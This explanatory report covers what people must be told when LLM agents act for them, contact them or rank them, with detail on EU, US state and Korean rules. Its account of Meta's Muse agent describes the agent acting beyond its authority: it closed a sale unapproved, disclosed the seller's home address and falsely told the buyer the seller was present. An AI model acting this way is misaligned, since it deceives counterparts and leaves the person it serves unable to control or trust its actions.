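# What people must be told when an LLM agent acts for them, talks to them or helps decide about them

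## LLM agents, the people they deal with, and what those people may need to know

An LLM agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal through several steps and to act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A plain chatbot only produces text. By the end of 2026 companies were selling agents as personal assistants and office software, and agents were writing to strangers, making purchases and screening job applicants. Legislators, regulators and researchers have therefore had to ask what the people affected have a right to know, and who has to tell them. Most of the answers are called transparency, but that word covers several duties to different people, and an organisation can easily fulfil one and neglect the rest.

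### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in software that runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a request, for instance to search a mailbox. The software carries out the search and adds the result to a running history, which the model uses to produce its next request. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete, or when a person or a built-in limit stops it.

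*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which the language model determines, while the system is running, which actions to take, how many and in what order, so nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand. A program that emails a receipt to every job applicant is not an agent under this definition, because a programmer fixed that step in advance. A program that reads an application, finds that a certificate is missing, writes to ask for it and withholds the score until the reply arrives would qualify.

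In its description of Singapore's framework for agentic AI, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the parts of an agent as a model, instructions, memory, planning and tools. Planning breaks a broad goal ("find me twenty good candidates") into smaller jobs. Memory carries information from one step, or one week, to the next. Tools turn the model's text into actions such as sending an email, adding a calendar entry or making a payment. People supervise agents less closely than chatbots, but the degree varies. A person may approve every action, only the payments, or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places agents on a range from specialised systems to general-purpose ones that shift between domains.

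Two consumer products of late 2026 are among the more general agents. Meta announced Muse in September, and each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Since November, Muse has also been able to phone businesses for paying subscribers to schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). OpenAI's rival agents are called Dots. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, uses the apps its owner connects and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and keeps working between conversations; the owner chooses what it may do alone and can pause it. At the start of December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026,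 *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

The same product also does office work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it declined a radio show request that clashed with his schedule, answered questions from a bookkeeper and drafted an email to a lawyer. One reporter's limited test is weak evidence of how well Dots work, but it gives a fair picture of whom they deal with. The radio producer and the bookkeeper had not signed up for an agent.

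### Three people behind the word "user"

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle the sale. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had struck a deal and given the buyer Robb's home address. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, adds the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. He asked whether the keyboard was available, got an immediate yes, agreed a price and drove over with his wife and daughter. When he texted from outside the building, Muse replied that Robb was there, but Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes and later received an apology, which Muse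 had also written.

The two men lacked different information. Usman did not know that software was writing to him, or that the seller had approved nothing. Robb did not know that a deal was under way, and although he had entered his address as the pickup location, he said he had never permitted Muse to give it to buyers. A line at the top of the chat saying "this is an automated assistant" would have helped Usman but not Robb.

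Everyday speech would call both of them users. Robb used Muse. Usman used Marketplace, and since he was typing messages that Muse answered, he was in a sense using Muse as well. A rule that "users" must receive some piece of information leaves open which of the two it protects. Three plainer terms keep the positions apart:

- The instructing person gives the agent its task, and the agent acts for that person. Robb was one.
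- A counterpart is a person whom the agent contacts or answers while doing the task, and who did not instruct it. Usman was one.
- An affected person is someone about whom the agent makes or influences a decision, whether or not the two ever exchange a word.

One person can hold two of these positions at once. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. A volunteer whose shift changes is an affected person, and if the dot writes to her about the change, she is also a counterpart.

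Sometimes the user, rather than the counterpart, is mistaken about whether a person or software is involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, describes internal posts showing that contractors had quietly placed some of the calls made through Muse. Meta's staff raised privacy concerns. A user who thought she had given a task to software may have had a stranger reading the details of her appointment, and she would have needed to be told.

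### Who has to do the telling

The duties fall mostly on organisations, which the law sorts by role. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the two main roles in EU law. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for payment. US laws often use the term "developer" instead. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, which means it takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. It does not need technical control of the system.

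A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. One that modifies another firm's generative system, say with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not themselves deployers, and neither is a person who uses an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Many private uses of Muse or Dots therefore have a provider and an instructing person but no deployer, so any duty that the law places only on deployers does not apply.

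### An employer, 1,000 applicants and two agents

In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. It has bought a recruiting agent from a software company, and one of its recruiters tells the agent to email the applicants, interview each of them by text chat and rank them. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the instructing person. Each applicant is a counterpart during the emails and the interview, and an affected person once the ranking begins. A former manager whom the agent emails for a reference is only a counterpart, because no decision about him is at stake.

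One of the applicants has her own agent, a consumer product that found the vacancy, filled in the form and now answers the scheduling emails. She is the instructing person for that agent, and anyone in the employer's personnel department who reads its messages is the counterpart. It is less clear whether she also counts as its deployer under EU law, because she is acting for herself but the Commission reads "professional" broadly enough to include occupational activity.

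### Disclosure, explanation and documentation

Disclosure means telling a person a relevant fact before or while they deal with the agent. The most familiar form is the AI notice, a statement that the person is dealing with an AI system and not a human. According to the Commission, this information should reduce risks such as impersonation, manipulation and fraud. It also helps people judge how far to trust what they read. An applicant who knows that software is interviewing her may spell out an abbreviation that a human recruiter in her field would recognise, or ask for a person when the questions stop making sense.

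The person instructing an agent needs a different kind of disclosure, and needs it before connecting an account, because a later warning is of little use. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card immediately has all the past transactions too, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

An explanation is an account of how and why a particular decision was made, given to a person it affects. It lets that person contest the decision. Suppose the recruiting agent misread a date and recorded a four-year gap in an applicant's career. She could not discover this from an AI notice. But if the employer tells her that the gap lowered her rank, she can send the correct date and ask for a new assessment.

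Documentation is standing written information about an agent's purpose, abilities, limits, tests and changes, available whether or not anyone has complained. An employer can use it to choose between two recruiting agents. It can also reveal patterns that an explanation of a single decision cannot. Suppose an agent shortlists 60 of the 400 applicants over fifty (15%) and 150 of the 600 younger applicants (25%). Each rejected applicant over fifty might receive an accurate explanation that covers only skills and experience, and none of them could tell from it that the agent rejects people their age more often. The difference in rates does not prove discrimination, but it is a reason to investigate. A table of selection rates does not, however, explain why any one applicant was rejected.

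The grid below applies the three duties to the three people in the recruiting case. It shows the information each person might find useful, which is more than any one law requires.

| | Disclosure | Explanation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructing person** (the recruiter) | The provider tells her which files and mailboxes the agent can open and what it may do without her approval. | The agent's report gives the factors behind each ranking, so that she can overrule it. | The provider supplies test results, known weak points and a record of changes to the agent. |
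| **Counterpart** (an applicant during the interview) | The agent's first message states that an AI system is writing on the employer's behalf. | The employer tells her why the agent cut the interview short or turned down her request for another date. | The employer keeps a public page on what the interviewing agent can do, what it records and how to reach a human. |
| **Affected person** (an applicant in the ranking) | The employer tells her beforehand that an agent will help decide who reaches the shortlist. | The employer gives her the main factors that lowered her rank and a way to dispute them. | The employer publishes selection rates by group, so that she or her lawyer can look for signs of discrimination. |

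Some cells matter more than others. A counterpart who is not also an affected person seldom has a decision to contest, so the former manager who gives a reference needs little beyond the notice. For a rejected applicant, the explanation matters most. The recruiter's row is easy to overlook because she chose to use the agent, but she cannot supervise it without knowing what it can do. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should, as a baseline, tell users the range of actions an agent can take, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

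### Why rules for chatbots fit agents badly

With an ordinary chatbot, the same person often types the question, reads the answer and bears the consequences. In those cases, a banner in the chat window, which the provider or deployer controls, reaches everyone concerned.

An LLM agent contacts people outside the chat window, by email, by telephone or through a marketplace's messaging system. These channels may have no place for a banner, and the recipient has not accepted anyone's terms of use. The provider often cannot know who the recipients will be. The European Commission acknowledges this, and wants providers to design the agent so that it discloses that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent's messages must therefore include the notice whatever the person instructing it asks for, and some of those people will prefer an email that looks as if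 they wrote it themselves.

Agents also work while nobody is watching. Robb's sale ran from first enquiry to apology without him. Agents in business software are often meant to work this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that start up when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved in the task itself. The recruiter in the example could in principle read every interview, but at ten minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take her about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The employer bought the agent to avoid that work, so she knows only what the agent's report contains about the interviews.

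Finally, agents pass work to other agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists coordination with other agents and systems as a defining attribute of agentic AI. The recruiting agent might send the CVs to one agent for summarising and leave the interviews to another, perhaps from a different provider. An applicant would deal only with the interviewing agent. If the summarising agent left out her degree and she was ranked low as a result, the employer could explain the ranking only if it had kept a record of what the agents sent each other.

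If the applicant has her own agent, she will see the employer's AI notice only if that agent passes it on. Her agent receives the employer's email, which contains a correct notice, picks an interview slot and files the message away. EU rules do not cover exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person, but this notice was meant for her.

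## Working out which rules apply

Few laws mention agents by name. An organisation that uses an agent has to deal with laws on data protection, consumer protection, product safety and automated decisions. Which of these apply depends on whether the agent writes to a person, ranks her, acts as her companion or produces content that she will see. The organisation's duties can therefore be very different for two agents built on the same language model.

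### Five questions

1. Where are the people whom the agent contacts or helps to decide about? Their location usually counts for more than the company's. According to the European Commission, a provider outside the EU falls under the EU's AI Act when people use its system's output in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the state's new law on automated decisions, covers every job applicant who lives in Colorado.
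2. Does the agent exchange messages with them? If so, rules on AI notices may apply. The Commission counts a single question and answer as an exchange, whoever starts it, but not a traditional out-of-office reply.
3. Does it influence a consequential decision, such as one on a job, a loan, a home or medical care? Data protection law and the newer laws on automated decisions may then apply, even if the agent never writes to the person.
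4. Does it simulate a relationship? China and several US states have special rules for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.
5. Does it generate content for other people to see or hear? The provider may have to build in a machine-readable mark, and whoever publishes the content may have to label it.

The duties add up. A notice that satisfies a rule about messages does nothing for a rule about decisions.

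### The recruiting agent in five cities

Suppose the employer's job is remote, and the 1,000 applicants write from Dublin, Leeds, Denver, Los Angeles and Seoul. The agent exchanges messages with all of them, but this gives only some of them a right to an AI notice.

In Dublin, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the software company to design the agent so that applicants learn they are dealing with an AI. In Leeds, an applicant has to rely on data protection law, because UK consumer law is of little use to someone who isn't buying anything. California's bot law doesn't cover job interviews, because it forbids deceiving people online about a bot's artificial identity only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a duty to disclose AI interactions, but the 2026 law that replaces it drops that duty, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing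 and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

Whether South Korea's AI Basic Act entitles the applicant in Seoul to notice depends on who counts as a "user". The Act requires companies that offer generative or high-impact AI to notify users in advance, and it counts hiring as high-impact. But it defines a user as whoever receives the AI product or service, and has a separate term for people affected by that product or service. On that wording, the employer that bought the agent is the user, so the notice goes to the employer rather than the applicant.

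The question about decisions matters more to the applicants, and the laws differ in how much an agent must influence a decision before they apply. Say the agent ranks all 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter carefully reads the top 50 files and invites 20 people.

- Colorado has the lowest threshold. An output counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and the statute lists ranking as an example. All 1,000 decisions qualify.
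- California's regulations on automated decisions apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. That describes the 950 applicants whose files nobody opened. It probably does not describe the 50, if the recruiter understood the ranking, looked at other information and had the authority to depart from it.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the 950 have a good case.

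Colorado's law can also cover some of an agent's tasks and not others. It excludes routine scheduling and communicating decisions, so the employer has duties under it when the agent ranks candidates but not when it emails them about interview slots. The law also exempts a tool that only summarises information for human review. But if the tool passes its summaries to the ranking agent and no human reviews them, the employer would be unwise to rely on that exemption.

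Article 50 of the EU AI Act already covers the interview. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to tell people that such a system helps decide about them, do not apply to recruitment until December 2027. Until then, the Act would not require applicants to be told about an agent that ranked them without writing to them, and the applicant in Dublin would depend on the GDPR.

The two remaining questions add few duties. The recruiting agent does not pose as a friend. Its emails are neither deepfakes nor published texts on matters of public interest, so the employer does not have to label them. The software company still has to consider the marking duty, which covers text. If the employer switched to video interviews and had the agent read candidates' emotions from their faces, notifying the candidates would not make this legal, because the AI Act prohibits emotion recognition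 in the workplace except for medical and safety uses.

One applicant uses their own agent, and the questions have to be answered separately for it. The agent writes to the personnel department, so Article 50 requires its provider to ensure that the people there are told they are dealing with an AI. It makes no decisions about them. But a personal agent with a long memory and a warm manner may come close to being a companion chatbot under California law, which exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity.

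### Dates, enforcers and penalties

| Regime | Trigger | Who owes the duty | To whom | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 50: interaction** | An AI system deals directly with people and this is not obvious | Provider | Anyone dealing with the system | 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
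| **EU AI Act, Article 50: content** | A system generates synthetic content; someone publishes a deepfake or an unreviewed text on public matters | Provider marks; deployer labels | People exposed to the content | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 | As above | As above |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk duties** | AI for listed uses, including employment, education and credit, or in regulated products | Provider and deployer | Deployers; affected people | 2 December 2027; in products, 2 August 2028 | Mainly national authorities | As above |
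| **GDPR** | Use of personal data; extra duties for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) | The person the data concern | 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities; private claims | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **UK consumer law** | A business deals with consumers | The business | Consumers | Current unfair-practice rules, 6 April 2025 | Competition and Markets Authority and others | 10% of worldwide turnover |
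| **Colorado SB 26-189** | An output materially influences a consequential decision | Developer; deployer | Deployers; affected people | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general only | $20,000 per violation, under the state's consumer protection act |
| **California bot law** | A bot deceives people online to sell or to influence a vote | Whoever uses the bot | People in California | 1 July 2019 | Public prosecutors, through unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation |
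| **California SB 243** | Companion chatbot | Operator | Users, with more for minors | 1 January 2026 | Private suits | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
| **California automated-decision regulations** | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Businesses under the state privacy act | Affected residents | 1 January 2027 | State privacy agency; attorney general | $2,663 per violation, $7,988 if intentional |
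| **Other US state chatbot laws** | Mostly companion or conversational chatbots | Operator | Users | New York, 5 November 2025; Oregon and Washington, 1 January 2027; Idaho and Nebraska, 1 July 2027 | Varies; private suits in Oregon and Washington | Varies; $1,000 per violation in Oregon suits |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | Product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | AI business operator | Users | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year |
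| **China, interim measures on human-like AI** | A public service simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Service provider | Users | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Up to suspension of the service |

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products. The duties also don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. A software company that sells its recruiting agent before December 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time. Article 50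 has no such exception for AI notices. Only the marking of generated content had a transition period, which ended on 2 December 2026.

Which EU authority supervises a system depends on whether its provider also built the general-purpose model inside it. If so, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, is in charge, which would make it responsible for OpenAI's Dots. A national authority supervises a recruiting agent that runs on another company's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to these authorities, including people who were never the provider's customers.

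The maximum penalties are hard to compare because some limit the total and others apply to each violation. A large provider with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million for a missing AI notice. A start-up is subject to the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Colorado counts each consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 200 applicants there could in theory face $4 million.

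A first offender in Colorado will probably pay nothing. Until 2030, the attorney general must send a notice and allow 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the fiscal year 2026–27, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they keep their rights under anti-discrimination law.

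Oregon instead lets individuals sue over companion chatbots for a fixed sum, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The risk of such lawsuits may deter companies more than a rare public prosecution. But these laws mainly protect people who talk to a chatbot for company, so they would help few of the strangers whom an office agent contacts. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah and Maine among the states with disclosure rules for chatbots more generally.

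### Who answers when provider and deployer differ

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

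In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

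The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund. The tribunal also did not consider what the airline might recover from whoever built the software.

Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance on existing law from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a firm is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. A firm that buys an agent should therefore check how the supplier trained it. A customer whom the agent misinforms does not have to find out who trained it.

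The CMA's guidance, however, is for businesses. Robb, who let Muse sell his keyboard, was a private seller, so the guidance would not settle who was responsible to a buyer in Usman's position.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives each company its own duties. If the recruiting agent interviews people without telling them it is an AI, the software company breaches Article 50, because that duty falls on the provider. The employer has separate obligations under the GDPR and, from December 2027, as the deployer of a high-risk system. Neither company can assume that the other's compliance covers its own duties.

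Colorado divides responsibility for discrimination according to fault. If the agent unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, the developer is liable only if the employer used the agent as the developer had intended, documented or marketed it. An employer that used a scheduling agent to rank people would itself be liable. Where the use was an intended one, the law voids any contract clause that shifts one side's liability for its own acts to the other. Goodwin expects this to push both sides towards testing that the law no longer requires.

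The CMA's approach is the simplest for the applicant, because she can go to the company she dealt with. Dividing responsibility by fault gives the developer more reason to prevent mistakes, but someone first has to establish who caused them, and the two companies will hold much of the evidence. Orrick warns that a business using a licensed chatbot may itself know little about the product's design.

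### Frameworks that only recommend

A company can ignore the following frameworks without breaking a law. They are still useful where the law is vague, and customers can write them into contracts.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is the only one of the four frameworks discussed here that is specifically about agents. It recommends that users learn what an agent can do, and it distinguishes between people who deal with an agent and employees who use one in their work. Under the framework, people who deal with an agent should know that they are doing so, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees should also receive training, because they have to supervise the agent. This distinction is close to the one between counterpart and instructing person, but the framework offers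 less to an affected person who never deals with the agent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call on organisations to make people aware when they are interacting with AI, including at work. Where feasible and useful, people should also receive plain information about the factors behind an output, and those it harms should be able to challenge it. The principles therefore cover people affected by AI as well as those who interact with it, though "where feasible and useful" gives companies a lot of discretion. The OECD also hosts a reporting scheme in which AI developers voluntarily publish answers about how they manage risks. These answers are more useful to a corporate buyer than to someone whose application was rejected.

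The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists transparency and explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but leaves each organisation to decide whom to tell and how much. NIST's newer work on agents, begun in 2026, deals mainly with technical standards, security and identity. Colorado's 2024 Act let deployers show reasonable care by following the 2023 framework. The new law has no duty of care, but Goodwin expects companies to keep using governance frameworks as evidence that they acted responsibly.

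The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is also voluntary, but signing it has a legal benefit because authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. The code covers only marking and labelling. The Commission leaves providers to work out adequate measures for AI notices using its guidelines.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The American rules in the table may not last, because the federal government has spent a year trying to override ("pre-empt") state AI laws. By the start of December 2026 it had not overridden any of those listed. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts so far have come from the executive branch and federal agencies.

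President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not repeal state laws, so the task force has to win in court to block them. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

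The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a different theory. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that secretly put another objective ahead of the user's own. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC accepts that its governing statute does not expressly override state law, but argues that the federal ban on deceptive practices may still override a state law that requires conduct conflicting with the ban. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. Even if the FTC is right, most disclosure duties would probably stand, because telling an applicant that she is talking to software does not distort the software's answers.

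The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a narrow pre-emption clause. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and apply their general laws. Under the clause as described, Colorado's notices to applicants and the companion chatbot laws would survive. Colorado's documentation duties for developers would be somewhat more vulnerable if a court read the clause broadly, but they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

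The bill's wording is still changing. Its forerunner would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and at a debate on 1 December the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still objected to a three-year term. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The Democrats take over the House in January, which makes her version more likely to pass there.

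*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also describes what the sides still disagree about. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard because differing state definitions burden small firms most. EPIC's Alan Butler accepts a national standard if it matches the strongest state protections. An employer that recruits nationwide still has reason to prepare for the state laws, because two of those in the table begin to govern hiring decisions on 1 January and no federal bill is likely to become law before then.

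### The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act

The EU may add to its rules. In its work programme, the Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. This consumer protection law would address matters such as manipulative design and subscription traps. A proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The preparatory work concerned how businesses treat consumers online, so the law could well cover agents that sell to consumers or handle their complaints. It is harder to predict how it would treat an agent that shops for a consumer. It would almost certainly not cover a recruiting agent, because job applicants are not consumers.

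## Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Many people who deal with an AI are entitled under AI law only to a notice saying so, which can be a single sentence. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers, is one of the broadest rules on this notice. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 cover most practical questions, such as who must receive the notice, where to put it and when to repeat it.

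### When Article 50(1) applies

A system falls under the article if it meets four conditions:

- **It is an AI system.** A simple program that answers every message containing "opening hours" with the same text is not one.
- **Its provider intends it to interact.** Information or actions must be able to pass both ways. A door that opens after scanning a face does not interact in this sense. Neither does a spam filter that merely lets people report junk mail.
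- **It interacts directly,** usually in real time or close to it. If an employee uses an AI tool to help phrase her reply to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee.
- **It interacts with natural persons,** which means human beings, including a company's staff. Calls between AI systems do not count if nobody intends the output to reach a person.

The recruiting agent's emails and interviews meet all four conditions. Its ranking of the applicants does not, because the Commission excludes decision-support systems that work in the background and only show their user a result.

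The exclusion for calls between machines is narrow. The recruiting agent may send CVs to a summarising agent without a notice. But if it hands the interviews to another company's agent, that agent has to identify itself to the applicants as an AI. The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report results, including results that rest on another AI system's output. The recruiting agent should therefore tell the recruiter that software wrote the summaries.

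### When a human checks the message

The guidelines do not exempt a provider from giving the notice merely because a person could step in. If a service mixes AI-generated and human replies, the AI-generated ones need a notice unless people have properly reviewed them, sent them and acted as the main correspondents.

The Commission does not define a proper review for this purpose, but it is more specific about review under a different exception, for published texts on matters of public interest. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a review counts under that exception only if the reviewer is competent to judge the text, has the time and information to do so, and has real authority to change or reject it.

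The same standard would make sense for emails. A recruiter who approves 1,000 messages in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each, too little time to review it. If she reads 20 invitations, corrects them, sends them from her own account and answers the replies herself, the applicants are corresponding with her and need no notice. They would need notice once the agent started answering the replies.

### Writing and placing the notice

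Each person must receive the notice no later than the first interaction. It must be clear, meaning that people notice it and understand it easily, and it must stand out from the surrounding text. Providers can choose the wording and technique, but they must explicitly tell people that they are not dealing with a human.

In a chat, the provider can put the notice in the first message, in a banner near the text field, or both. An email can carry a label at the top. On the telephone, the agent should say at the start of the call that it is an AI, and may need to repeat this after an interruption or when its role changes, for instance from taking a booking to selling insurance. A distinctive tone can help callers with impaired vision recognise the system, but it is not enough by itself. Neither is an icon or coloured frame, which the Commission recommends using alongside text. The Commission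 considers it best practice to combine different forms of notice, but allows for the limited resources of small companies.

The guidelines also list techniques that are insufficient on their own:

- **A line in the terms and conditions.** Many people never read them.
- **An invisible watermark or metadata.** The recipient cannot perceive it, although the provider may still need it to comply with the separate duty to mark generated content.
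- **The word "assistant".** Plenty of human beings have that job title.
- **"Services on this website use AI".** A visitor cannot tell from this whether the chat she has opened is one of those services.
- **"This system uses LLMs".** Someone who doesn't know the abbreviation learns nothing, and someone who does may still think that a person is typing with the help of software.

Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions. A language model does not always follow its instructions, but if the email tool adds the notice to each outgoing message, neither the model nor the recruiter can leave it out. The duty applies anew to each person, so having the notice in every message also helps when an applicant forwards an email to someone else, who may then reply to the agent without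 having seen any earlier message.

### One notice or several

In most cases, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. Adding more doesn't always help, because people stop noticing a message that appears constantly, an effect known as banner blindness. An early draft of an Oregon law would have required a notice before every response from a companion chatbot, but the legislature dropped this requirement from the version it passed.

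The Commission expects reminders where the risk is higher. Its examples include:

- conversations with children, older people, people with disabilities and people with low literacy
- long exchanges in which someone may be distressed or become attached to the system
- advice on money, insurance, law or health, and the handling of complaints
- situations in which people need to stay aware of, and in control of, what an agent is doing.

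None of the examples is a job interview, but some of the 1,000 applicants will belong to the groups named in the first example. A label that stays on the screen throughout the interview would remind them that they are dealing with an AI and would not interrupt anyone.

Some disclosures depend on the conversation rather than a schedule. The agent has to identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. If an applicant writes "I hope I'm not keeping you from your lunch", the agent should say it is an AI system before asking the next question.

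### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but it must be able to demonstrate that. The Commission borrows the standard from EU consumer law and applies it in two steps. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience, and then considers what an average member of that group would realise.

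The threshold is met only if there is "almost no doubt left", and it is not enough that people know in general that chatbots exist. The table pairs the guidelines' examples of cases that meet the threshold with examples of cases that do not.

| Obvious: no notice needed | Not obvious: notice needed | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot on an online platform | Developers do not expect a human reviewer, but customers may expect a human at a helpdesk |
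| A character in a game that only one person can play | A lifelike avatar in virtual reality | No other person could be controlling the game character |
| AI in a home appliance that only helps to operate the appliance | A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal | The pet imitates a living thing |

A provider cannot rely on the exception if children, older people or people with disabilities may use the system and would find it less obvious that it is an AI. Most chatbots for the general public therefore do not qualify. The appliance example shows that a consumer product still can, presumably because its users already know they are dealing with a machine.

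The exception could treat the recruiter and the applicants differently in the recruiting case. The guidelines treat it as obvious that an internal assistant for trained, AI-literate staff is an AI, and they mention personnel departments. The agent might therefore not have to notify the recruiter, although it must notify every applicant. This is in tension with the advice that agents identify themselves at key steps to the people instructing them, and a cautious provider would label the agent's reports anyway.

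Other laws can require disclosure even when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. If a company sells subscriptions to an AI coach, the fact that the coach is an AI may be an essential characteristic of the service. If so, EU consumer law requires the company to disclose it before the customer is bound by the contract.

### Other tests for when to give notice

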